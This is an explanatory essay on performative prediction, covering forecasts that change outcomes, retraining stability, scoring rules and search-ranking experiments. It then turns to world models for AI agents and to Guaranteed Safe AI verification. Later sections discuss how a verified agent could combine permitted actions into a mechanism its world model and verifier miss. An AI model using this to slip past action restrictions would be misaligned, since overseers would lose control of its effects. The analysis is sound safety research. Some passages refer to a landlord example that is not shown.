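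Chemla and Hennessy (2021), in *Equilibrium Counterfactuals*, show how the mistake biases estimates. Companies can deduct interest payments from their taxable profits, so a high tax rate encourages them to borrow, while the cost of a possible bankruptcy discourages them. Suppose a firm's debt, as a percentage of its value, equals the tax rate it expects minus a number c that stands for bankruptcy costs. The current tax rate is 35 per cent, but firms foresee a cut to 21 per cent. If c is 5, they hold 21 − 5 = 16 per cent debt. An economist who assumes they expect the rate to stay at 35 per cent will conclude that c is 35 − 16 = 19, almost four times its true value. In Chemla and Hennessy's more realistic calculation, based on the American tax cut of 2017, the economist overestimates bankruptcy costs eightfold.

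The bias can also go the other way, and in some cases the estimate falls when the true value rises. People who expect a policy may change their behaviour before it takes effect. Data from before the policy then don't reflect the old mechanism alone, which complicates the use of a policy variable.

Chemla and Hennessy propose a way to remove the bias under certain technical conditions. The economist assumes that firms expect a certain tax rate, estimates c, and works out which rate the government would choose given that estimate. The economist then repeats the calculation with the new rate until the expected and chosen rates match. In the example, the calculation can stop at 21 per cent if the government would choose that rate when c is 5. The method requires firms to foresee the government's choice correctly and the economist to know how the government turns estimates into policy.

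This bias disappears for a policy that nobody has thought of yet, since firms can't prepare for a tax they have never imagined. But the economist has no record of how people respond to such a policy, or to the prospect of one. Chemla and Hennessy quote the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who wrote in 1962 that whether an equation is structural depends on "the domain of modifications anticipated". Two economists who disagree about which equations are structural can therefore both be right if they have different modifications in mind.

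## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast can change people's expectations just as a new policy can, and the forecast may then be wrong because people believed it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he thought any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that made it wrong. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because predicting rain doesn't affect whether it rains.

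Machine-learning researchers use the term performative prediction for a forecast that changes the outcome it forecasts when it is published or used. Some forecasts fulfil themselves. If a video site predicts that you will like a video and shows it prominently, you are more likely to watch it. Others defeat themselves, as when drivers hear that a road will be clear and so many take it that it becomes congested.

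### A forecast that comes true

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to this kind of doubt in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper. If forecasters know how people will respond to a forecast, they can look for one that will be right after people respond.

Suppose an agency announces each January what share of a city's new restaurants will close by December. Lenders read the forecast, and the gloomier it is, the less credit they give. If the agency forecasts a share f, the share that actually closes is

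R(f) = 0.2 + 0.6f.

If the forecast is 0.3, then 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38 of the restaurants close, so the forecast is too low. A forecast of 0.5 is correct, because 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 of them then close.

The three economists proved that such a forecast always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. At a forecast of 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and at a forecast of 1, it can't be higher. Without jumps, the outcome must therefore equal the forecast at some forecast from 0 to 1.

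The agency can find this forecast, even if it doesn't know R, by publishing each year's result as the next year's forecast. If it starts at 0, a fifth of the restaurants close, so the next year it forecasts 0.2. After that it forecasts 0.32, 0.392 and 0.435, and the forecasts approach 0.5.

This doesn't always work. Suppose a gloomy forecast instead prompts the city to help restaurants, so that R(f) = 1 − f. A forecast of 0.5 would again come true, but an agency that starts with a forecast of 0 will forecast 1 the next year and keep alternating between the two. If it moved its forecast only halfway towards the latest result, it would reach 0.5 in one step.

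### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought these ideas into machine learning, where a model usually makes a separate prediction for each person or firm from features such as a restaurant's rent and location. Its central concept is the distribution map, a function that takes any model someone could deploy and returns the data that would result.

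They call a model stable if no other model would have lower error on the data that arise when it is deployed. Retraining a stable model on those data produces the same model. A model is optimal if no other model would have lower error when each is tested on the data that arise from its own deployment.

The restaurant forecasts show how far apart the two can be. Count each restaurant as 1 if it closes and 0 if it survives, and measure error by the average squared difference from the forecast:

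| Forecast | Restaurants that close (%) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 35 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 65 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.20 |

The only stable forecast is 0.5, the one that comes true, and it has the largest error in the table because individual outcomes are hardest to predict when half the restaurants close. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that a forecast can pass every calibration test and still have the largest error of any available forecast.

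Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce error. Learning means fitting the model to the existing data, and steering means changing the data to make them easier to predict. Suppose the agency has been forecasting 0.5 and considers forecasting 0 instead. On the existing data, that would double its error from 0.25 to 0.50. But after publication only a fifth of the restaurants would close, so the error would be 0.20.

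Forecasts of 0 and 1 are both optimal, although four times as many restaurants close under the second. If the agency measures only accuracy, it therefore has no reason to prefer the forecast that saves restaurants. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes the same danger in hospitals. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, more of those patients will die and the model will look accurate. A model that predicts which patients are likely to be readmitted may look inaccurate because staff acted on its warnings and kept those patients well.

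### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. Their condition involves three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting how much probability has to move and how far.
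- The strong convexity γ is a minimum for how fast the slope of the loss rises as the model's parameters change. (The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce.)
- The smoothness β is a maximum for how much that slope can change when the data change by one unit.

Retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if ε < γ/β.

To see why, take two models a distance d apart. Deploying one instead of the other shifts the data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. The slope is zero at the best model for the data and rises by at least γ per unit of distance, so this change moves the best model by at most βεd/γ. Retraining both models therefore multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same model from any starting point.

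In the restaurant example, raising the forecast by 0.1 raises closures by 0.06, so ε is 0.6. The squared error (y − f)² has slope 2(f − y) in f, which changes by 2 for each unit of f or y, so γ and β are both 2. Since ε is less than γ/β = 1, retraining must converge, and the distance from the stable forecast should shrink to 0.6 times its previous value each year. The forecasts 0, 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392 fit this, since they are 0.5, 0.3, 0.18 and 0.108 below the stable forecast of 0.5. With R(f) = 1 − f, ε is 1, which fails the condition.

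Perdomo and colleagues also prove that any stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of any optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change when the data change by one unit. For the restaurants, L is 1 and the limit is 0.6, which rules out no forecasts because every possible forecast is within 0.5 of the stable one. The guarantee is useful only when the data respond much less strongly to the model than they do here.

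### What the distribution map leaves open

A distribution map gives the data that result from deploying a model, without equations for how the model affects them, so it can represent any effect of deployment, including new mechanisms. For example, once the agency starts publishing its forecasts, an insurer might start selling cover against closure at prices that depend on the forecasts. A causal model of the restaurants would need new variables to represent this insurance.

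The drawback is that someone must know the map or explore it by deploying models. Before its first forecast, the agency only has data from years without one, which are compatible with any response to a forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) classifies problems by how much the deployer knows about the map. Deployers who can simulate the response can retrain as often as they like without deploying anything, while others have to learn from the data that each deployment produces.

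The data a model produces is enough to check whether the model is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how each alternative model would perform on the data it would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data these models produce gives no reason to change them.

Knowing the sensitivity helps a little. If the agency forecasts 0.5, sees half the restaurants close and knows that ε is 0.6, it can calculate that between 20 and 80 per cent would close if it forecast 0. The error would then be between 0.20 and 0.80, compared with 0.25 now. A forecast of 0 might therefore be better, but the agency has to publish it to find out. A limit on the sensitivity is also an assumption about models that nobody has deployed. When Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit score, they used real financial records but specified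 for themselves how applicants would respond.

They also assume that the map never changes, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data. Lenders who have seen several false alarms may ignore later ones, which would break this assumption. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) therefore uses a version with memory, in which the current data and the deployed model together determine the next data. The deployer still doesn't know the function that combines them.

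*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) relaxes a different assumption by letting deployment change in any way how common each kind of case is. But every kind of case that was possible before deployment must remain possible afterwards, and no new kind may appear. If the forecasts led someone to open a type of restaurant that the city had never had, the analysis would no longer apply.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, object to searching for stable points at all. They think that a model and the institution using it keep changing each other, so officials should expect to go on monitoring and adjusting. This seems right for most public services, but the convergence theorem is still useful, because retraining is one way of adjusting and officials would want to know whether it is likely to settle or swing back and forth.

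### A rescue fund changes the map

Suppose the city now founds a rescue fund, which gives grants to struggling restaurants in any year when the forecast is 0.5 or more. Lenders leave rescues to the fund and stop reacting to the forecast. 80 per cent of the restaurants close without grants, and 20 per cent close with them. R is therefore 0.8 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0.2 for forecasts of 0.5 or more.

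| Forecast | Share closing before the fund existed | Share closing with the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 0.49 | 0.494 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.2 |

No forecast comes true any more, and even the closest one is off by 0.3. The 1954 theorem doesn't apply, because the response jumps at 0.5. If the agency keeps publishing last year's result, its forecasts will alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar threshold to show that a stable model may not exist.

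The fund is a new mechanism, since grants now depend on the forecast. An agency that knew R for every possible forecast under the old map would still get the next year wrong, because the map only covers the effects of deploying different models, and the fund isn't a model. One could add a policy variable for the fund, with a separate map for each setting, but the agency would have no data on the second map until the fund opened.

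Randomising can help in a limited way. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can remain calibrated even when the response jumps, by choosing forecasts partly at random. With the fund in place, the agency could toss a coin each January to choose between 0.49 and 0.51. If 80 per cent of the restaurants close after a forecast of 0.49 and 20 per cent close after 0.51, the average over many years is 50 per cent, which matches the average forecast. The forecasts look calibrated to someone who rounds both to 0.5, but checking them separately shows that each was off by about 0.3 every time.

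Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest forecasting the outcome under each possible response instead. The agency could announce that 80 per cent of the restaurants will close if the fund stays out and 20 per cent if it steps in. Both statements are true whatever the fund then does. Their example is an epidemic forecast that leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the predicted infections. Forecasting infections both with and without distancing avoids the problem.

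This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the condition the forecaster has named. If lenders also reacted to the forecast, the agency would have to make its forecasts conditional on their behaviour too. Boeken and colleagues prove that the causal graph alone guarantees a correct forecast only when the named conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome. The forecaster therefore needs to know those routes. An agency that hadn't heard about the fund wouldn't think to mention it, and before the first grants it would have no record from which to learn the 20 per cent.

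### Paying for honest forecasts

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not want to give it. Clients can pay forecasters by a scoring rule, which bases the payment on the forecast and the outcome. A rule is proper if honesty gives the best expected score. One proper rule deducts the squared error, but honesty may not give the best expected score under this rule if the forecast affects the outcome.

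Suppose a restaurant owner asks a consultant about two sites and will take the one with the better forecast. The true chance of success is 50 per cent at the harbour and 25 per cent at the station. If the consultant is honest, the owner opens at the harbour and the forecast's expected squared error is 0.25. If the consultant gives the harbour 20 per cent, the owner opens at the station and the expected error falls to 0.19. The lie halves the owner's chance of success and goes undetected because nobody opens at the harbour. The numbers come from an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work. They also prove that, in general, no ordinary scoring rule avoids such problems.

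They propose two remedies. One is to pay the consultant according to how well the owner does, for example with a share of the profits. This encourages the consultant to steer the owner to the harbour, but not to give an accurate percentage. Adding a small ordinary score fixes that, provided the score is too small to outweigh the difference between the two sites.

The other remedy is to remove the part of the error that no forecaster could have avoided. If p is the true chance and f the forecast, the expected squared error is

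(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The last term is 0.25 at the harbour and 0.19 at the station, which is why the consultant gained by lying. If the client estimates this term from repeated outcomes and subtracts it, only (p − f)² remains, and the consultant no longer gains by steering the owner towards the more predictable site. The same correction makes 0.5 the best forecast in the original restaurant example. The error of 0.20 for a forecast of 0 consists of 0.04 for being wrong and 0.16 for unpredictability, whereas the error of 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 comes entirely from unpredictability.

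However, the correction doesn't penalise the lie about the harbour, because there are still no results from there. It also needs at least two outcomes for each option that people take, so it suits a consultant with many similar clients better than one who advises on a single site.

### What recorded predictions can reveal

A deployer may be able to learn part of the distribution map from existing records. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) model a person's features as affecting the outcome both directly and through the prediction. If the deployer can work out what the outcome would be for any combination of features and prediction, they can use a new model's predictions to evaluate it before deploying it.

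Suppose a school predicts each pupil's next exam mark ŷ from the last one, x, and teachers expect more of pupils with high predictions. The new mark is y = 0.5x + 0.5ŷ. If the school always predicts that the mark will stay the same, so that ŷ = x, its records fit three different equations equally well:

| Equation | Last mark 4, prediction 4 | Last mark 4, prediction 8 |
|---|---|---|
| y = x (predictions have no effect) | 4 | 4 |
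| y = 0.5x + 0.5ŷ | 4 | 6 |
| y = ŷ (only predictions matter) | 4 | 8 |

As with the tenant's log, we can't use these records to separate two quantities that always move together. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect is not identified in general when the features completely determine the prediction, and they give three situations in which it is identified.

If the school randomly raises or lowers each prediction by one point, some pupils with a last mark of 4 get a prediction of 3 and others get 5. Marks will then average 3.5 in the first group and 4.5 in the second, so each extra predicted point must raise the average mark by half a point. This result covers only the predictions that the random changes can produce, so it doesn't show what would happen if the school predicted an 8 for these pupils.

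Suppose the school predicts a pupil's next mark as ŷ = x²/10, where x is the last mark, and we know that the last mark directly affects the next one linearly. Any curve in the relation between the two marks must then come from the prediction. This inference assumes that the two effects add up and that the direct effect is simpler than the model, but the records can't confirm these assumptions.

If the school predicts only a pass or a fail, pupils just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike but get different predictions. A jump in their new marks at the cut-off shows the effect of the prediction there. Applying that estimate to pupils far from the cut-off requires assuming that the effect is the same for everyone.

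Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results on census income data, to which they added an effect of predictions. When the effect wasn't identified, giving a learning program the old predictions as an extra input made its forecasts under a new model worse. The program forecast well in each of the three favourable situations.

The analysis assumes that a prediction affects only the person it is about. Teachers have limited time, so telling them to expect an 8 from everyone might not help anyone. All three methods also require records of predictions that have already influenced outcomes, which a school that has never made predictions doesn't have.

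### Reordering search results

The most direct way to learn about a distribution map is to change what people see and record what they do. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes measuring how much, on average, a firm could change its users' outcomes by choosing a different algorithm. It estimates from existing data that moving an advert from the second slot on a search page to the first raises its clicks by about 21 per cent.

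Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured such effects in an experiment. They had in mind a 2017 case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension randomly left the results alone, swapped two of them, or hid adverts and shopping boxes.

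Between September 2023 and January 2024, the researchers recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 participants. Google's top result got 43 per cent of the clicks in its usual place and 24 per cent when a browser extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. When Google showed a shopping box, the top result got 66 per cent fewer clicks in second place below adverts and boxes than in first place on a page without them.

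Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked these results by their clicks would therefore keep its existing order, even if another order was better. Google's order still seemed better than the alternatives, because its top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension put them there.

The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. The results for Bing, the other search engine in the study, came from only about 600 searches. The experiment also measured small changes that users apparently didn't notice. A similar experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, had to end after a week because the quality of the results suffered. If a search engine made such changes permanently, users might lose trust in it or leave,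 and the effects could be quite different.

### A formula that traders carried

The best-known claim that using a model made it more accurate concerns share options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, and an options exchange opened in Chicago the same year. In a 2003 article, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued that prices moved towards the formula partly because traders used it, so the formula did not simply describe an existing pattern.

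Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried onto the exchange floor. If the sheet valued an option at 10 dollars and the market price was 13, a trader who trusted the sheet would sell, pushing the price down. In the exchange's first months, prices were often far from the formula's values, but by the late 1970s they were usually close. If MacKenzie and Millo are right, publishing the formula created a mechanism, because option prices came to depend on a calculation that had not previously affected them.

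MacKenzie later distinguished three grades of performativity, which De Unánue and Sobrino summarise. In the weakest, people use a model. In the next, using it changes what they do. In the strongest, which MacKenzie calls Barnesian, using the model makes the world more like it. De Unánue and Sobrino claim that deployed machine-learning systems reach at least the middle grade.

Critics accept that prices moved closer to the formula's values but offer other explanations. The formula may have been a good account of what options are worth, in which case prices would have approached its values anyway as trading became cheaper and more competitive. MacKenzie and Millo themselves attribute part of the convergence to changes in the market. In 2011 the former traders Espen Haug and Nassim Taleb argued that option traders had relied on older rules of thumb and had never really used the formula.

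The historical record has the same weakness as the school's. Traders had one widely used formula, so the data don't show whether prices would have moved towards a different one. Later events suggest that prices didn't depend only on the sheets. After the October 1987 stock market crash, traders began to charge much more than the standard formula implies for options that protect against a large fall in prices. They have done so for decades, although they all know the formula.

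## World models for AI agents that change their surroundings

An AI agent that plans ahead predicts the results of its own actions and then carries some of those actions out. This gives it a more direct influence on what it predicts than an agency that forecasts restaurant closures, which affects them only through the people who read its forecasts. Many planning agents use a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. The agent runs possible plans through the model and picks the one with the best predicted result.

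If a plan involves building something, the world model may have to predict how an object absent from its training data will behave. Prediction errors matter for safety as well as performance, because one family of safety proposals would check an AI's actions against a world model before allowing them.

### Actions as inputs

A typical world model takes the current state of the environment and an action, and returns the next state. Yu and Inamura write this as an equation in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026):

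next state = f(current state, action, noise).

To evaluate a long plan, the agent feeds each predicted state back into f along with the next action.

Every action the robot can take, such as turning a screw a quarter turn, is already a possible input to f, and fitting a thermostat is a long series of these inputs. In the landlord's model, by contrast, no setting of any variable corresponded to the electrician's visit.

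But f can still be wrong about the combined effect of the series. Suppose a robot learned its world model in rooms where timers run the heaters. It has lifted boxes, driven screws and joined wires thousands of times, so it correctly predicts the result of each step in fitting a thermostat. After the last connection, the heater starts to respond to the room's temperature, which no heater did in the training data. If the model still uses the timer's settings to predict when the heater will run, it will predict the wrong temperature from then on.

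With 20 kinds of movement, there are about ten trillion possible series of ten, and fitting a thermostat takes far more than ten movements. A world model therefore has to predict the results of most series from their resemblance to ones in its training data. This works well for stacking boxes, where each step adds a little to the result. It can fail when the last step connects parts that had behaved independently until then, and more training on individual steps wouldn't fix this.

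World models can also be wrong about familiar actions. Yu and Inamura point out that these models usually learn which states tend to follow an action in the records, whereas planning requires predicting what the action causes. For example, a model trained on the tenant's log without weather data would predict that heating a room makes it colder.

### Fine detail and coarse variables

How a world model fails depends on what its states can record. Suppose one robot's model records only the outdoor temperature, the indoor temperature and the heater's output, while a second robot's model records the position of every object in the room, including the wires and switches.

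The three-number model can't always distinguish a room with a thermostat from one without. On an odd date with 13.25 degrees outside, the timer in a room without a thermostat runs the heater at 3 kW, and the room is at 19.25 degrees. A room with the thermostat has the same readings, because the thermostat sets the heater to 4 × (20 − 19.25) = 3 kW. If someone lights a fire in the grate, the heater's power falls in the second room but not in the first, so no function of the three readings can predict both results.

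The detailed model has different states for the two rooms, so it could get both right. Whether it does depends on whether it has learned rules for wires and switches that hold in new arrangements, or only how heated rooms usually behave.

Coarse models are mostly enough for people. Lange and Kording compare two accounts of a broken vase. In one, kinetic energy turned into stress and cracks spread through countless molecules, and in the other, the cat knocked the vase off the shelf. The second is far simpler and more useful to the owner. But the fall turned one object into hundreds, so a model with variables for only a single vase cannot represent the pieces.

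Lange and Kording call the human environment open-ended, meaning it keeps producing things that are truly new. They think people cope by exploring and by building new causal models when they need them. Researchers have tried to give machines both abilities.

Yu and Inamura propose an agent that keeps revising its causal model. After each step, an update rule computes new equations from the agent's current equations and its history of actions and observations. The new equations can contain new causes, but the list of variables stays the same, so the agent could never add a permit price that wasn't already on the list. Because the revisions draw on past experience, the agent would learn about a thermostat mainly after someone had switched one on.

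### Writing a model for the occasion

The system in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) can add variables. Its input is a short story about a sports contest, with some questions. It builds a causal model for that story alone, in four steps:

1. A language model translates the story and questions into code, which may mention variables that nobody has defined yet.
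2. The language model writes out relevant background knowledge in English and lists which variables depend on which.
3. It turns this into a probabilistic program, which defines each variable's distribution and how it depends on the others.
4. A standard algorithm runs the program many times, keeps the runs that match the story and uses them to answer the questions.

In one story, a tug-of-war player called Kay pulls a shoulder muscle. The system wrote a program in which each player has a 5 per cent chance of being injured this way in any match, and an injured player pulls with 30 per cent less strength from then on. If Kay has a strength of 100 and faces an opponent with a strength of 80 who tries equally hard, Kay wins when healthy but loses when injured, because the injury reduces Kay's strength to 70. A model with variables only for strength and effort could not have taken the injury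 into account.

The injury came from the last of three experiments, which tested how the system handled new considerations. Twenty people read stories about tug-of-war or canoe races and predicted the result of a future match. They then wrote comments, in the style of a sports commentator, meant to shift their own predictions in a given direction. From the 81 comments, the researchers removed those that had failed to shift the writer's prediction, were longer than one sentence or seemed to be written by a language model. They then chose nine that each gave one new fact about one athlete.

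Another 20 people read the nine stories with these comments and answered eight questions about each. The questions covered the athletes' strength, their effort and the results of new matches. People gave five answers to each question, which let them show how unsure they were.

The system answered the same questions ten times, writing a new program each time. Its answers matched people's about as closely as the answers of one random half of the participants matched those of the other half. The same language model matched people less well when it answered directly or reasoned in words first, and the gap was larger here than in the two experiments without comments. In the earlier experiments, the model sometimes overreacted to surprises, such as by rating a team as weak after a single unexpected loss.

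The contests were fictional, so the experiment could test whether the system reasons as people do, but not whether either was right. The 30 per cent loss of strength was the language model's guess. People's answers also varied a lot, which made it easier for the system's answers to be as close to theirs as theirs were to each other. The nine comments were a tidy selection that left out general remarks about the world, such as that it was raining.

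If this system were told that an electrician was fitting a thermostat, it would probably write an equation in which the heater's output rises as the room cools, because so many texts describe thermostats. That would improve on the landlord's three equations. But the system would have to guess how strongly the thermostat responds to each degree, and a bad guess could make its prediction wrong by several degrees.

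The system was better at combining concepts than at inventing them. It could not interpret comments about what happened before or after a particular match until the researchers added a ready-made way of handling time to its examples. Wong and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and they suggest that larger or specially trained language models might do better. Current models are far more capable, but if nobody has described a device, even a current model would have to work out its behaviour from its parts.

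### An agent that looks for new structures

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that explores to learn several causal graphs and a rule for which one applies in each state, much like a meta-causal model. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked.

The agent stores a small set of patterns, each with a table giving the probability of an arrow between every pair of variables. A neural network matches the current state to the nearest pattern. The agent earns a reward for reaching states in which the arrows are uncertain. An arrow with a probability of 0.5 adds 1 bit to this reward, while one at 0.99 adds about 0.08 bits. The agent also tests arrows by setting one variable and checking whether this helps to predict another.

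Zhao and colleagues tested the agent in a simulation called Chemical, in which objects influence one another and the causal graph depends on the objects' current states. In one version the graph switches between "full" and "fork", and in the other between "full" and "chain". The researchers corrupted the values of two, four or six objects and measured how accurately each method predicted the next state. The strongest competitor, FCDL, also learns several graphs but doesn't explore out of curiosity. The averages over eight runs were:

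| Version | Corrupted objects | Curious agent (%) | FCDL (%) | Plain neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 2 | 63.2 | 57.8 | 31.1 |
| Fork | 4 | 50.5 | 49.3 | 30.4 |
| Fork | 6 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 32.4 |
| Chain | 2 | 52.0 | 50.7 | 28.7 |
| Chain | 4 | 49.8 | 48.8 | 26.5 |
| Chain | 6 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 24.2 |

Most of the gain seems to come from learning several graphs. A method that learns a single causal graph scored 35 to 42 per cent, while the curious agent usually beat FCDL by only one or two points. The curious agent's scores had standard deviations of 4 to 14 points across runs, so these small leads are weak evidence that curiosity helps. The agent also earned the highest average reward in a robot-arm task, 3.19 compared with 2.85 for the next-best method.

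The agent doesn't need to be given the number of graphs. When it had room for four and the environment had two, it learned some near-duplicates and still predicted well. But even with a spare slot, it can't learn the right graph for a mechanism that has never operated. The corrupted values in these tests were unfamiliar, but the environment still switched between the same two graphs, so the results don't show how the agent would perform with a third.

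Curiosity of this kind wouldn't lead the agent to a thermostat either. In a room where the heater runs on a timer, the agent would soon be almost certain that the indoor temperature doesn't affect the heater, and it gets almost no reward for an arrow it is certain about. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the observed state determines which graph applies, which isn't true for an agent that sees only the three temperature and heater readings. They acknowledge that no series of interventions can reach some states, and that real interventions are costly. If a device were dangerous, the agent would have to expose itself to the danger before learning what it was.

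### Proofs about a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking an AI system mathematically before it acts. The approach combines a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

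Some researchers argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance that an AI system is safe. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. But other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. Their driving would then depend on the cars in a way it didn't during the test.

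A proof can fail for the same reason. If the drivers in the world model never adapt to the cars, the proof is valid only for drivers who never adapt. Because a proof covers only the futures that the world model can express, Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the range of possibilities where feasible. This is the right requirement, but it is very hard to meet if the system can create mechanisms.

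They rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide:

- **Level 0:** there is no explicit model, only assumptions hidden in the training data.
- **Level 1:** the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read.
- **Level 2:** machine learning generates causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models they already trust.
- **Level 3:** experts have fully checked the causal models.
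- **Level 4:** someone has proved that the model is a sound summary of the laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** no model is necessary, because the specification holds in every possible world.

Level 5 suits specifications about a system's output. One example is translating a program into another programming language. If the specification requires only that the two programs always give the same results, the proof doesn't depend on what happens outside the computer.

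For more complicated surroundings, they suggest that language models could write probabilistic programs that serve as world models, as Wong and colleagues' system later did for sports stories. They expect accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. People can read such a program and question its 30 per cent figure, which isn't possible with a trained simulator. But the landlord's three equations were correct until the electrician arrived, so an expert who checked them before then would have found no error.

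Dalrymple and colleagues also saw the proofs as a serious obstacle, because writing them took so much specialised work. AI systems have since become much better at producing computer-checked proofs. That makes the world model a more important bottleneck, because a theorem prover can't detect an equation missing from the model.

### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody could build a sufficiently accurate world model. One of their answers is that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps. A plan that is provably safe in the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For a plan with 1,000 steps, the guarantee is only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million.

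The limit on ε must also hold after a new device starts working. The robot's model might be almost perfect while the robot carries boxes and drives screws, then wrong at every step once the thermostat is running. An error rate measured before the installation does not predict these later errors.

Another argument is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This is persuasive for the effects a plan aims at, but less so for its side effects. An irrigation project in Malaysia produced the second rice crop its planners wanted, but they didn't foresee how it would affect wages. An AI could likewise achieve its goal without an accurate model of everything a safety specification covers.

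Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage over testing, but nothing in an explicit model marks what it omits, such as the arrow missing from the landlord's graph.

### Keeping the agent within the model

Designers can deal with these gaps by forbidding actions that the world model doesn't cover. For models derived from physics, Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest a specification that forbids the system to leave the conditions in which the theories are known to be accurate. A household robot might be allowed to turn the heater's dial and open windows, but not to touch the wiring.

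A list of permitted actions can stop an agent from creating new mechanisms only if those actions can't be combined to make one. A robot that may move objects, drive screws and join wires can install a thermostat using only permitted actions. To prevent this, the restrictions would have to apply to sequences of actions, and the verifier would have to detect the thermostat before it started working.

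Even a robot that is only allowed to turn the dial can make the heater depend on the room's temperature, by reading a thermometer every minute and adjusting the dial. If the verifier has the robot's rule, it can handle this by adding the rule to the world model as the heater's new equation. It has no such rule for a tenant who changes their habits because of the robot.

Restrictions also rule out some useful actions. A robot that may only take actions its model covers can't install a useful new device, even if the device would be safe.

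### Proving safety for a range of mechanisms

The verifier can also allow for many possible mechanisms at once. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which they doubt any readable model could predict accurately. The world model would contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe under all of them.

The two models that differed only in a sign illustrate this. Suppose the equation is Y = 2X + U + cPW, and we know only that c lies between −3 and 3. When X and W are both 1, Y averages 2 without the action and 2 + c with it, which could be anything from −1 to 5. If the specification requires this average to stay above zero, the verifier can approve doing nothing but not the action. If engineers can show that c is at least −1.5, the range narrows to 0.5 to 5 and the verifier can approve the action.

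The range shows a danger that an average over all values of c would hide. But someone has to justify the limits on c, and can't do so with data from before the action. The verifier will reject nearly everything if the limits are too wide, and may approve something harmful if they are too narrow.

Physical limits are sometimes enough for a guarantee. If the heater can't produce more than 7 kW and the outdoor temperature stays at or below 10 degrees all winter, the room can never be warmer than 10 + 2 × 7 = 24 degrees, so the verifier can guarantee that it stays below 25. This holds whether the heater is controlled by a timer, a tenant, a thermostat or a device nobody has invented yet. The verifier can't guarantee that the room stays above 15 degrees, because some of these might leave the heater off on a cold day.

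Level 4 world models rely on the same idea. Their predictions must include every outcome the detailed physics allows, and may include others. In the room example, this guarantee depends on T = O + 2H and on there being no other heat source, so it would fail if the tenant bought a paraffin stove.

### Watching for departures

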